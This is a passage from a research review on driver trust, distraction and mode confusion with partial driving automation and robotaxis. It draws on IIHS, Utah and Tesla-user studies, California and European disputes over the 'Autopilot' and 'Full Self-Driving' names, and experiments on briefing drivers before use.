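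The hours of use fit that account. Group C's drivers averaged two hours with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight, more than half the three and a half hours it took for trust in adaptive cruise control to level off. Drivers in groups A and B averaged 16 to 18 minutes over the whole month. Their increase in trust may be the start of the learning curve, and group C may have gone through it within days, too early for a comparison of fortnights to detect.

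The other IIHS trial followed 14 newcomers to Tesla's Autopilot for a month in a 2020 Model 3. At the time, Autopilot checked attention through a sensor in the steering wheel. If it detected no hands, it showed a reminder, then escalated to louder alarms, and finally slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the drivers set off 3,858 warnings in just over 12,000 miles. From the first week to the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% while escalations fell by 64%. Sixteen escalations ended in a lockout, 12 of them with the same driver.

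Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Finding windows of opportunity* that drivers had learned the timing of the reminders. The drivers responded faster, but also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. About half of the warnings came when a driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough, so the warning count alone exaggerates their inattention. This does not affect the gaze and activity data.

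These drivers got a reminder about every three miles, with a clear consequence for ignoring it, and within weeks they had an accurate picture of how long they could look away before the car reminded them. But on most trips they got no feedback about whether the car would cope with the road while they looked away.

### A stricter comparison

Researchers at the University of Utah found less reason for concern. They lent 30 people with no Level 2 experience one of five models from Tesla, Cadillac, Volvo and Nissan for six to eight weeks of motorway commuting. In most field trials, drivers choose when to switch the automation on. If they choose quiet stretches of road, where they would have texted anyway, the automation will appear to cause texting. To address this, the Utah team told drivers not to use the automation on one randomly chosen day each week. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A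 Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* describes the purpose as controlling for differences in road, weather and traffic.

The team coded 297 hours of video, with painter's tape over part of the screen so that the people scoring the drivers' behaviour could not see whether the automation was on. Drivers texted more and did more secondary activities overall during automated driving than when they had chosen to drive manually. Compared with control days, when they were not allowed to use the automation, only listening to the radio increased. Signs of fatigue were higher during automated driving than during self-chosen manual driving, but no different from the control days.

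Distraction grew over the weeks, both with and without automation. Drivers handled their phones more the longer they had the car. Texting was unusually rare in the first week, perhaps because drivers were not yet used to the cameras, and was roughly stable after that. Throughout the study, drivers used automation for more than 70% of the coded driving, but they used it less when traffic, weather or roadworks made driving harder. The researchers call this adjustment to the demands of the road *functional vigilance*, and it is at least some evidence of calibrated reliance.

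Warnings from the car became more frequent over the same weeks. The researchers attributed this partly to drivers testing the system's boundaries and partly to more relaxed monitoring. Some drivers considered the warnings a nuisance and silenced several a minute. The Tesla drivers in the IIHS trial behaved much the same way.

Much of the disagreement comes from what automated driving was compared with. IIHS compared Pilot Assist with manual driving that the drivers had chosen, and the same comparison also made automation look bad in Utah. If drivers chose quieter roads for Pilot Assist, that could explain part of the difference within each IIHS group. This explanation is less convincing for groups A and B, where distraction more than tripled with Pilot Assist but changed much less in manual driving, though those groups have very little data. The Utah results are also limited, because only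 12 of the 30 drivers were still contributing video in week eight, and a difference that isn't statistically significant in a sample of this size may still be real.

The claim that automation *causes* growing distraction is weaker than the IIHS headlines suggest. But the level of distraction is a problem even if Group C's drivers would have been just as distracted in an ordinary car, because they were doing something else for a third of the time they should have been supervising.

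None of these trials shows that rising trust caused the behaviour. The Utah team surveyed drivers' trust during the loan, but in its video analysis it did not link the answers to what individual drivers did. In an experiment on brief driver education, people whose trust grew more also had minds that wandered more. This fits the complacency account, but a correlation can't show which came first. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, based on interviews with 60 drivers in Australia, found that over-reliance and complacency were common, alongside declining driving skills and a changed tolerance for risk. Drivers' own accounts help explain why people look away, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens.

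### Passengers who cannot test the car

Robotaxi riders go through the same loop with less to learn from, because they receive no attention reminders and cannot take the wheel to feel how the car handles. *Users' Trust Evolvement in Fully Driverless Robotaxis During First Ride* (2026) examines how trust develops during a person's first driverless trip on real roads, and how the rider, the system's design and the traffic affect it. Kraus and colleagues' model predicts that trust changes fastest during this first ride. Researchers would need to study repeated rides to establish whether trust then settles within a few rides, as it did with adaptive cruise control.

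Even regular riders learn mostly about the car's comfort and everyday competence. If a fleet has one serious crash in every 100,000 rides, someone who takes 100 rides has about a 0.1% chance of being in one. Riders therefore learn almost nothing from experience about the risk that matters most, and depend on outside information, above all news reports and regulators' decisions.

Kraus and colleagues place information of this kind mainly before first use, but a robotaxi customer can also read about a crash between rides. Walker and colleagues suspected that media coverage had led their drivers to expect too much of Level 2 cars, and a report of a single crash could easily make riders expect too little if it leaves out how many rides went well. Riders can reasonably infer from a regulator's permit that the service met some minimum standard, but the permit can't help them decide when to trust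 the car more or less, because it is the same in clear weather and heavy rain.

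## What do users think each operating mode can do?

Mode confusion covers two errors. Drivers may be wrong about which mode is on, or they may know the mode but misjudge what it can do or who is responsible while it is on.

Teslas make a useful example because many of them have had two driver-assistance systems. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), Tesla describes Autopilot as steering, accelerating and braking within a lane, while Full Self-Driving (FSD) can also obey traffic signals and change lanes. Both are Level 2, so the driver has to supervise either of them. Suppose a driver whose car has both comes to a red light:

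| | Driver expects too much | Driver expects too little |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about which mode is on | Thinks FSD is on when it is Autopilot, waits for the car to stop, and runs the light into crossing traffic | Thinks Autopilot is on when it is FSD, and brakes although the car was about to |
| Right about the mode, wrong about what it does | Knows FSD is on, assumes it never misses a red light, and is looking at a phone on the day it does | Knows FSD is on, believes it ignores traffic lights, and brakes at every one |

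An investigator who knows only that the car ran the light can't tell whether the driver mistook one mode for the other or read "Full Self-Driving" correctly but expected too much of it. A clearer display might help with the first error, but it wouldn't help with the second.

Needless braking is the milder mistake. A Level 2 driver is supposed to step in when in doubt, so braking at a red light is understandable. But a driver who does it every time benefits little from the system and may surprise the driver behind.

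Being able to drive the car doesn't make FSD responsible for it. Someone who thinks FSD is in charge is mistaken about responsibility, even if it has never missed a traffic light.

### Which mode is on?

A driver can't always tell the mode from how the car behaves. To the average driver, a very good SAE Level 2 system and a Level 3 system may appear to do the same thing, according to 2018 guidance from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), quoted in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026).

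Sharing control makes it even harder to know what the car will do. Some of the Tesla drivers whom Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed keep FSD on but press the accelerator when it hesitates at a junction. The car still steers, but the driver now partly controls the speed. To supervise this safely, the driver needs to know not only that FSD is on but also what the car will still do while the pedal is down, in particular whether it will brake. Some of the interviewees were also unsure what the car's basic indicators meant.

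Wilson and colleagues (2020) studied trust and mode confusion in a Level 2 car on public roads. Mode confusion is difficult to study in traffic because a wrong belief only shows when the driver acts on it, for example by letting go of the wheel after the steering assistance has switched off. A driver who is confused for a minute on a straight road, but keeps both hands on the wheel out of habit, looks the same as one who isn't confused, so researchers who count visible cases will probably count too few. Trust may also prolong the confusion, since a driver who trusts the car has less reason to check the display.

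Crashes are not much better evidence. In the best-known case, Walter Huang died in 2018 when his Tesla Model X steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash partly to the system's limitations and partly to Huang's overreliance on it while he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone.

That finding doesn't suggest that Huang was wrong about which mode was on. He may not have been wrong about its abilities either, because he had told his family that the car had steered towards the same barrier before. "Overreliance" describes what he did but doesn't establish what he believed. The case shows that failed supervision can be fatal, but it is weak evidence for either kind of mode confusion.

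### Guessing from the name

There is more evidence on the second error, and much of it is about names. In a survey for IIHS published in 2020, Teoh asked just over 2,000 US drivers about the names of Level 2 systems then on sale: Autopilot (Tesla), Super Cruise (Cadillac), ProPILOT Assist (Nissan), Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) and Traffic Jam Assist (Audi and Acura). Teoh gave the drivers the name without the brand and asked whether they thought it would be safe to do various things while using the system.

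For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other names. More people also thought it would be safe to text, read or talk on a phone with Autopilot on, and 6% thought they could take a nap, against 3% for the other systems.

These guesses had little to do with what the systems could do. The belief that drivers could take their hands off the wheel was most common for Autopilot, which required hands on the wheel. At most a third of people believed this about Super Cruise, the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving.

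The survey measured first impressions, though, and most car buyers learn more about a system than its name. The result is also partly out of date, because Tesla has since stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the US. It still matters for people who borrow or rent a car, because they may know little more than the name.

### What regular users believe

In a 2022 survey for IIHS, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli asked about 600 regular users of three systems, roughly 200 for each, whether they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving. Among Super Cruise users, 53% were, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for ProPILOT Assist.

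Autopilot came second among users but first among people who had only the name, which suggests that the name was not the main influence on users. Super Cruise probably ranked higher among users because it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long stretches, which feels more like being driven than the word "Cruise" suggests. The three groups had also chosen different cars, so they may have differed before they used the automation.

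Being comfortable treating a car as self-driving is not quite the same as believing that it is. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024), in *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'*, asked about belief more directly. They interviewed 103 Tesla users between February and June 2022, for an average of 78 minutes each. Users first responded to four statements, each followed by "Is that correct?":

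| Statement | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The current Autopilot does make driving autonomous" | 17% | 79% | 3% |
| "Autopilot is a hands-on feature" | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| "There are no safety issues with Autopilot" | 75% | 14% | 11% |
| "Tesla FSD Beta is safer than a human" | 22% | 63% | 16% |

FSD Beta was the test version that Tesla was then offering to owners. Most of these users had the basic facts right, but 17% were wrong about whether their car drives itself, which is a large share. I would treat the 75% figure more cautiously.

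The statement is negative, so "yes" could mean "yes, there are no issues" or "yes, there are". On this question, Nordhoff and Hagenzieker quote a user who said that Autopilot is "not perfect" and that the driver has to "babysit" it.

Among the same users, about 93% trusted Autopilot and none distrusted it, whereas 42% trusted FSD Beta and 36% did not. This is a real-world example of what Lee and See call functional specificity, because people trusted one mode much more than another in the same make of car, and often in the same car. Lower trust in FSD Beta was reasonable because it attempted harder driving, including on city streets. Whether 93% was too high for Autopilot depends on what people trusted it to do. One user, for example, would have sent "a 90-year-old grandmother" on a road trip with it.

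Nordhoff and Hagenzieker note that their users understood the system better than those in the IIHS survey. This may be partly because of who took part. The researchers recruited through Tesla groups on social media and through participants' contacts. Of the participants, 91% were men and 30% were engineers, and on average they had used Autopilot for more than two years. The questions also differed. A driver can know that Autopilot is a Level 2 system and still be comfortable treating it as self-driving on a quiet highway.

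Both sets of figures date from 2022, and far more people now use FSD, the more capable system. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* that FSD passed 1.48 million subscribers in July 2026. Today's subscribers are probably less expert than the early testers, so the share of users who know that Autopilot does not make driving autonomous may now be lower than the 79% in the 2022 figures.

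### Where the beliefs come from

Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed 17 FSD users between March and July 2024, all with at least six months' experience. Ten said they got their information from YouTube and one from X, while the other six fell under "other" or "self". Fifteen of the 17 used FSD for at least 90% of their driving.

Several users had taught themselves. One let the car "do its thing" and learned from what happened, and another learned by watching her husband. A third said FSD comes with no instruction booklet. But Tesla shows warnings and documentation on the car's screen when an owner enables these features, as one of the 2022 interviewees mentioned, so at least some users seem to skip or forget them.

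Online videos can make users' beliefs about the system more or less accurate. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker found that videos of the system reaching its limits helped people calibrate their trust, while videos that exaggerated its abilities led to overtrust and misuse at first. Viewers mostly see what owners choose to post, and a clip of a perfect drive through a storm doesn't show the drives on which the owner had to grab the wheel.

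Tesla's most effective message may have been the email it sent people before they first used FSD Beta, which warned that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told them to keep their hands on the wheel. One user concluded, "By definition, I'm not allowed to trust it." Nordhoff and Hagenzieker think the email led to appropriate use at the start, but they don't know how long the effect lasted. Warnings from the manual faded for adaptive cruise control users, which suggests that the email's effect may not have lasted long either.

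Other users had started with almost no instruction. One drove with no hands on the wheel until the car gave a warning, and blamed a lack of training. Another found Autopilot frightening and had little trust in it because it followed other cars so closely, not knowing that a menu setting controlled the distance. After changing the setting from 1 to 6, the driver called Autopilot "the best thing possible for me".

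Even a correct belief can go out of date, because Tesla changes the software without changing the name of the mode. One of the 17 users described having to "restart" trust after each update and work out again what the car could and couldn't do. Others noticed that one fault had disappeared and a new one had appeared. Someone who learned FSD's weak points from a two-year-old video may now be watching for the wrong ones, whereas the owner's manual for a 2015 cruise control stayed accurate for the life of the car.

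Drivers' existing opinions also affect how they interpret what the car does. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) searched 99 of the 2022 interviews for passages in which users linked a manoeuvre to safety or trust. In 13 passages, users felt safe about the car's lane changes, and in four of these the car had not done what the driver expected. One driver noticed that the car kept its indicator on longer than people do, and took this as a sign that it was the better driver. Another watched the car move into a lane that didn't look faster, and was impressed when it turned out to be.

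They may both have been right, but a driver who takes everything odd the car does as a sign of skill will be slow to notice a real mistake. The counts are small and come from a keyword search, so they show that this happens, but not how often. In all 21 passages where users described braking as unsafe, the car had failed to do what they wanted, so their good opinion of it had limits.

### Correct beliefs and careless driving

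Nordhoff and Hagenzieker found that a correct mental model did not prevent misuse. One user agreed that Autopilot is a hands-on feature but said its mistakes on the highway happen slowly enough to catch with hands off the wheel. This user held the wheel on the highway only "to appease the system".

In an even clearer case from the 2024 interviews, one user explained very well that a supervising driver has to watch the traffic and also watch the car for mistakes, like having "almost 2 sets of drivers". The same person had fallen asleep on the highway with FSD on. Better information about the mode would have made no difference, because this user already understood the job.

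Drivers also seem to know that they have to supervise the car, even when they are vague about the law. One of the 17 told Mukherjee and colleagues, "You are the only person responsible for your safety," which is close to a correct description of the driver's duty at Level 2. Liability after a crash is less clear. Mukherjee and colleagues cite work by Widen and Koopman, who argue that existing US law has no settled way to divide liability between a supervising human and a computer that is steering. A driver who is unsure about liability may therefore understand the law correctly.

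### The dispute over names

Regulators have focused on the names Tesla gives its systems. In December 2025 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided that Tesla had broken state law by using "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleadingly in its marketing. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, the case concerned advertising since May 2021 that allegedly implied the cars could, or might later, drive autonomously. A judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV accepted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty, and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot".

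California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed in February that Tesla had complied by no longer using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. The company had already changed "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise. Tesla had gone further in January by discontinuing Autopilot as a standalone product in the US and Canada. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that this also pushed owners towards FSD, which costs $99 a month. For American buyers, Tesla has therefore dropped the name that did worst in the IIHS survey, but the remaining name still contains the words "self-driving".

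Tesla has also dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe. When Dutch regulators approved the system in April 2026, they stressed that a car equipped with it "is not self-driving". On 6 October the German transport ministry published an account of its September talks with Tesla. The ministry considered the name misleading, and Nedelea reports that Tesla offered to call the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" instead. Germany now supports approval across the EU. Within days the new name was on Tesla's European websites, while the US site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). ntv's *Tesla nennt Fahrassistent nicht mehr selbstfahrend* (2026) notes that this was the second time Tesla had renamed the system.

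Tesla says that both Autopilot and FSD require a "fully attentive" driver with hands on the wheel. In support, the company can point to its warning email, the in-car messages and the word "Supervised". Its critics reply that many people who hear a name never read the warnings, and that the words "full" and "supervised" conflict.

In October, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had allowed Tesla customers in California to bring class actions over the company's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that there was no proof that all of these customers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The court did not decide whether Tesla had misled any of them. Its reasoning fits the interviews,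 in which different users had learned about the same system from YouTube, a spouse or trial and error.

In a separate complaint in September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic member of Congress from Illinois, wrote to the US transportation secretary about Tesla drivers who appear to be asleep. He cited an NBC News report that found 43 videos of such drivers, 17 of them from 2026. Claims Journal reports that Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

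The 43 videos are weak evidence of how common sleeping is among well over a million subscribers, since most sleeping drivers are never filmed and some of the videos could be staged. The videos also don't show what the drivers believed. Some may have thought the car could drive without them, while others, like the man in the 2024 interviews, may have known it couldn't. Krishnamoorthi's questions, which matter whatever the system is called, were mostly about safeguards, including whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's driver monitoring when something blocks the cabin camera or the driver wears sunglasses or a hat.

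### Does a name change behaviour?

The IIHS name survey shows that a name can change what people think is safe. To show that a name changes behaviour, researchers would have to give drivers the same system under different names and watch what they do. An AAA Foundation experiment combined a name with training, so it can't isolate the effect of the name.

The nearest behavioural evidence is also about training. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker describe a 2021 study by Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin in which some drivers received training that exaggerated what the automation could do. These drivers were more likely to let go of the wheel and look away from the road. But on the test track, the training had no significant effect when they used partial automation, and it did not affect their trust in a steering feature. If exaggerated training has such a mixed effect, a name alone probably has a small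 one, at least over a single session. A name might have a larger effect over several years of advertising, or on people who never receive training.

Tesla's change of name in Europe could provide a better test. Researchers could compare drivers who subscribed shortly before the change with those who subscribed shortly after, measuring how often each group looks away from the road. They would have to allow for other changes made at the same time, such as the limit on speeding that Tesla agreed with the German ministry. Many of the later subscribers will also have heard the old name for years, which would make any effect harder to find.

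One driver in the 2022 interviews had written an entire email at the wheel of a Tesla Model X, knowing that its cabin camera was not monitoring the driver, but could not do the same in a Model 3, where the camera was. The driver presumably held the same beliefs about the automation in both cars.

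## Does explaining the modes before driving calibrate trust?

Carmakers could correct many wrong beliefs about a mode before the first drive, but most owners get little instruction. They learn mainly by trial and error, from brochures or from the manual, and only a minority learn anything from a dealer. Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2019), in *User Education in Automated Driving*, note that a manual can run to 500 pages, with only a small part about automated driving. They also recount that Endsley, a human-factors researcher, was introduced to a Tesla Model S with Autopilot through brief verbal descriptions and, after repeated questions, an unstructured practice drive.

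Valentine, Smit and Kim (2021), in *Designing for calibrated trust*, interviewed 16 experts about what goes wrong before a buyer first uses a car. The interviews suggested that companies should tell buyers what the system is for, what its limits are and what the driver remains responsible for, and that companies mostly overlook the last of these. One expert complained that data scientists can't explain their work to the colleagues who have to write the advertisements and train the dealers. This is expert opinion, and it doesn't show that better-informed buyers have better-calibrated trust.

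### Promising too much, or warning too much

In 2013, Beggiato and Krems published an experiment in which three groups of 17 people read different descriptions of the same adaptive cruise control. One description was correct, one left out the system's problems, and one added problems the system did not have. Everyone drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times over six weeks.

According to *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, Beggiato's dissertation, the groups' understanding of the system converged. After using it, all three had moved towards the picture held by the correctly informed drivers. Their trust developed differently:

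- **Correct description:** trust rose steadily.
- **Over-critical description:** trust started lower, but also rose steadily.
- **Idealised description:** trust started slightly higher, then fell steadily and did not recover.

Drivers who had read the correct description met the same problems as those who had read the idealised one, but only the second group lost trust. Beggiato concludes that failures need not damage trust if drivers know about them beforehand. Similarly, Kraus et al. found that a warning beforehand reduced the effect of a malfunction.

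It is harder to tell whether any group's trust was calibrated, because the experiment had no target level of trust to compare it with. The system was the same for everyone on all three drives, so the right level of trust was too. If the correctly informed drivers' trust kept rising, it was either too low at the start or too high at the end.

The evidence on behaviour is clearer. During each drive, participants also worked on a visual task, which they could do less of when they expected trouble. Correctly informed drivers cut back on the task when a situation arose that the system might not handle, while those who had read the idealised description did so only after encountering the problem. On a real road, that first encounter could be a crash, which is a strong argument for explaining the system's limits in advance.

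Drivers in the over-critical group forgot the problems they never encountered. This made their picture of the system more accurate, because those problems were invented. But a driver can't tell an invented problem from a real one that is rare, so learning from experience could also lead drivers to forget real problems.

In a related experiment for the AAA Foundation in 2020, Singer and Jenness introduced two groups to the same Level 2 system, which was already on sale. They called it "AutonoDrive" for one group and emphasised its abilities and convenience. For the other group, they called it "DriveAssist" and emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. The AutonoDrive group expected the system to handle more situations and was more willing to do other things while using it. A short introduction can therefore change beliefs and stated intentions about an identical system, though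 the experiment is weaker evidence of what drivers would do after a month with it.

### Higher trust in a car that usually fails

In *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018) propose *informed safety*, which means telling people a system's safe limits and how it works so that they can adjust their trust. Their simulator experiment also varied how good the car was, which is necessary for testing calibration.

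Participants sat in the passenger seat of a Level 4 car and held an emergency stop button. Each ride around the University of Warwick campus lasted about ten minutes and included five hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out and a traffic light hidden by fog. A weak version of the car could handle one of the hazards, and a strong version could handle four. In the main comparison, 21 people rode twice in the weak car and 12 rode twice in the strong one. Before the second ride, a researcher read them an illustrated script about what the car could and couldn't do.

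The scripts described the car's limitations bluntly. One said that the supplier had saved money by fitting a single low-quality camera, and explained why cameras struggle in fog or against a bright sky. Another warned that the car might not know who has priority at a roundabout. Khastgir and colleagues wanted people to understand the reasons as well as the rules. Someone who knows how the camera fails can work out that low sun is a problem too, even if the only rule they were given was about fog.

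| | Weak car, before explanation | Weak car, after | Strong car, before explanation | Strong car, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards the car could handle | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Trust in the system (0–100) | 32.4 | 65.4 | 54.2 | 70.5 |
| Needless stops per ride | 0.47 | 2.67 | 2.41 | 1.67 |
| Rides ending in a crash | 100% | 38% | About half | 42% |

People's trust in the weak car doubled after they were told how poor it was. The difference between the two cars' trust ratings shrank from 22 points to 5, although the strong car could handle four times as many hazards. If the explanation had brought trust closer to capability, the difference should have grown. By Lee and See's definition, resolution got worse, although Khastgir and colleagues suggest that the ratings converged because people had calibrated their trust.

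The wording of the question may explain part of this. The researchers told participants that trusting a system means believing that "it does what it says on the box", and the explanation had changed how the car was described. Someone who had heard that the car was bad in fog, and then saw it fail in fog, could reasonably rate it highly because it matched its description. If many people answered this way, the ratings measured trust in the description rather than in the car's driving.

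Crashes could also have affected the ratings. A ride ended as soon as the car crashed, and all 21 people in the weak car crashed on their first ride, so they all gave their first rating just after a crash. Only eight of them had just crashed when they gave their second rating. In the video experiment by Ayoub and colleagues, ratings fell after a crash and recovered after a success, so trust in the weak car might have risen here even if the script had taught people nothing.

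A control group was meant to rule out the effect of experience. Its 15 members rode once in each car, half of them starting with the weak one, and heard only that the two systems came from different suppliers. Their trust hardly changed between rides in either order. But nobody rode in the same car twice without an explanation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the script from the effect of a second attempt. Experience could also explain the fall in crashes, since people who had just crashed on the campus route had good reason to press the button earlier the next time.

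Khastgir and colleagues treat needless stops as a sign of distrust, and conclude that giving people a lot of information about a very weak system is not a good solution. The needless stops may instead reflect the scoring rules. Participants gained 200 points for a necessary stop, lost 200 for a needless one and lost 10,000 for a crash. If *p* is the chance that the car can't handle the hazard ahead, stopping earns 200*p* − 200(1 − *p*) points on average, and not stopping loses 10,000*p*. Stopping is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is above about 0.02, ignoring the one point that participants earned for each second of automated driving.

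A participant with perfectly calibrated trust would therefore have stopped at any hazard with more than a 2% chance of a crash, and most of those stops could be needless. First rides in the weak car also ended early, which left less time for needless stops. The increase from 0.47 to 2.67 may reflect longer rides and sensible caution as much as distrust.

The researchers also asked about trust *with* the system, meaning a person's ability to work around its limits. It rose by 16 points for the weak car and 6 for the strong one, but the overall change was not statistically significant. Some participants complained that the car gave no warnings. A passenger who knows that a camera struggles in fog still can't tell whether the car has seen a particular traffic light.

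### A manual, a video or a quiz?

Forster and colleagues tested what people understood about a car with two modes, much like the BMW 7 Series. All 24 participants worked for BMW. They first read a short description of a Level 2 and a Level 3 system, including the driver's duties in each. Eight people received nothing more, eight read a four-page owner's manual, and eight took an on-screen quiz of seven questions about switching between modes. When someone chose a wrong answer, the quiz explained what would have happened and returned to the question.

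The participants then rated statements about each mode from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). All of the statements were true of the Level 3 system and false of the Level 2 system.

| Statement | Mode | Correct answer | Description only | Manual | Quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speed limit applies when switching it on | Level 2 | 1 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| | Level 3 | 7 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
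| It is unavailable on some stretches of road | Level 2 | 1 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| | Level 3 | 7 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Lane keeping matters when switching it on | Level 2 | 1 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| | Level 3 | 7 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

People who had read only the short description got two of these restrictions backwards, understandably assuming that the less automated mode had more conditions for switching it on. A Level 2 system can be available almost anywhere because a human is supervising it. The manual corrected both errors. People who took the quiz learned that lane keeping matters at Level 3, but the three groups did not differ significantly on whether it matters at Level 2.

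The participants then switched between modes in a simulator while an experimenter scored them from 1 (quick and correct) to 5 (needed help). Those who had read the manual did best at switching from manual driving to Level 3, scoring 1.9 against 3.5 for the description-only group. The quiz helped most with switching from Level 2 to Level 3 (1.4 against 2.9). The three groups scored about the same, between 2.8 and 3.0, when switching from Level 3 down to Level 2.

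That last result matters most for supervision, because a driver who switches from Level 3 to Level 2 has to start watching the road again. Neither the manual nor the quiz made this switch easier. The experiment did not test whether drivers watched the road afterwards.

The statements were mostly about the conditions for switching a mode on, and the results include no trust ratings. Learning these conditions might even lead to overtrust if a driver assumes that a mode available everywhere works well everywhere. Each group had only eight people, and BMW employees with ten minutes to read four pages probably learn more from an owner's manual than most drivers would.

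In another simulator experiment, *Is text-based user manual enough?*, Chen, Guo and Ebnali (2023) used a written, video or interactive guide to teach people to operate a Level 3 system. On a written test, the text group scored lower than both other groups on strategic knowledge, and lower than the video group on the steps for operating the system. The interactive guide also improved takeovers. Feinauer's thesis reports a simulator study with 65 people in which game-like instruction improved motivation, understanding and reliance. Practice and feedback seem to help more than text alone.

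### Five minutes of instruction in Japan

An experiment at the Japan Automobile Research Institute, published in April 2026, measured trust before and after instruction, and again after people had used the system. The 55 participants were licensed drivers who had never used Level 2 automation. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three briefings:

- **Minimal (20 people).** The car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must monitor the road and take over when an alert sounds.
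- **Capability-focused (15 people).** This briefing described how cameras at the front and rear detect other vehicles, why poor images make detection worse, and why an alert might then come late.
- **Limitation-focused (20 people).** This briefing concentrated on the boundaries. It said that rain or fog could degrade the sensors and delay alerts, and that the system would switch itself off when it reached its limits.

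The two longer briefings differed less than their labels suggest. Both included the top speed of 100 km/h, the effect of bad weather and the risk of a late alert. The capability-focused version was closer to Khastgir's approach of explaining how the system works, while the limitation-focused one was closer to a list of rules. The researchers did not check whether participants had taken in the difference.

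After a short practice on a straight stretch of motorway, participants supervised the car for 15 minutes at about 80 km/h in a realistic moving simulator. At the end, the car in front braked harder than the automation could manage, and an alert told the driver to take over. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 at four points:

| Briefing | On arrival | After the briefing | After practice | After the drive |
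|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 58.5 | 60.0 | 68.5 | 68.0 |
| Capability-focused | 50.7 | 56.0 | 68.0 | 64.0 |
| Limitation-focused | 52.3 | 57.5 | 70.3 | 71.8 |

Trust rose in all three groups, with no significant difference between them in how it changed over time. The researchers conclude that trust came mainly from direct experience.

In the table, average trust among all 55 people rose by about 4 points after the briefing and 11 after the practice drive, then fell by about 1 over the main drive. Most of the increase came from a short practice in which nothing went wrong. The last rating came just after an emergency, so the main drive may have raised trust and the emergency lowered it again. Either way, people had become more comfortable with the car without seeing much of what it could do.

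The briefings may still have had different effects. After the drive, average trust was 3.8 points higher in the limitation-focused group than in the minimal group. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations gives a 95% confidence interval from about 6 points lower to 14 points higher. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderately large effect.

Takeover times did differ. Half of the capability-focused group reacted within about 2.1 seconds, compared with about 2.8 seconds for the limitation-focused group. At 80 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres in the extra time. The researchers had predicted that people who had heard about the limits would react faster.

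The minimal group's median was about 2.7 seconds, nearly the same as the limitation-focused group's, but the difference between the capability-focused and minimal groups was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that explaining how the system works is better than listing its limits, but it doesn't show that either is better than saying almost nothing.

There are other reasons to be careful with the reaction times. The capability-focused group was the smallest, and its members were on average seven years younger than those in the limitation-focused group, so their age may have made them quicker. The results also list reaction times for 21 people in the limitation-focused group, one more than the researchers assigned to it.

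More importantly, everybody heard an alarm. Responding quickly to an alarm is only part of a Level 2 driver's job, because the driver also has to notice problems that the car misses. The eye-tracking evidence on whether drivers were watching for such problems was mixed. The capability-focused group looked longer at the automation status display around the moment when another car cut in, but the three groups did not differ on the measures that the researchers had chosen in advance to show how well people scanned the road.

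The limitation-focused briefing also had little chance to help, because it warned about rain and fog, and the simulated drive had neither. A braking car caused the emergency. The researchers suggest that these drivers may have been waiting for visible signs of trouble, such as bad weather. They reported that their minds wandered for 39% of the drive, compared with 28% and 29% in the other two groups. This difference could be due to chance, but it would fit with drivers who were warned about bad weather relaxing when the sky is clear.

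### Right 75% of the time, or wrong 25% of the time

Whether an explanation describes a system's capabilities or its limits changes what people take from it. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, tried to change only the wording used to describe reliability. A system that is right 75% of the time is also wrong 25% of the time, so people with calibrated trust should respond to both descriptions in the same way. Psychologists often find that people react more strongly to possible losses than to possible gains, which suggests that stating how often the system is wrong would lower trust.

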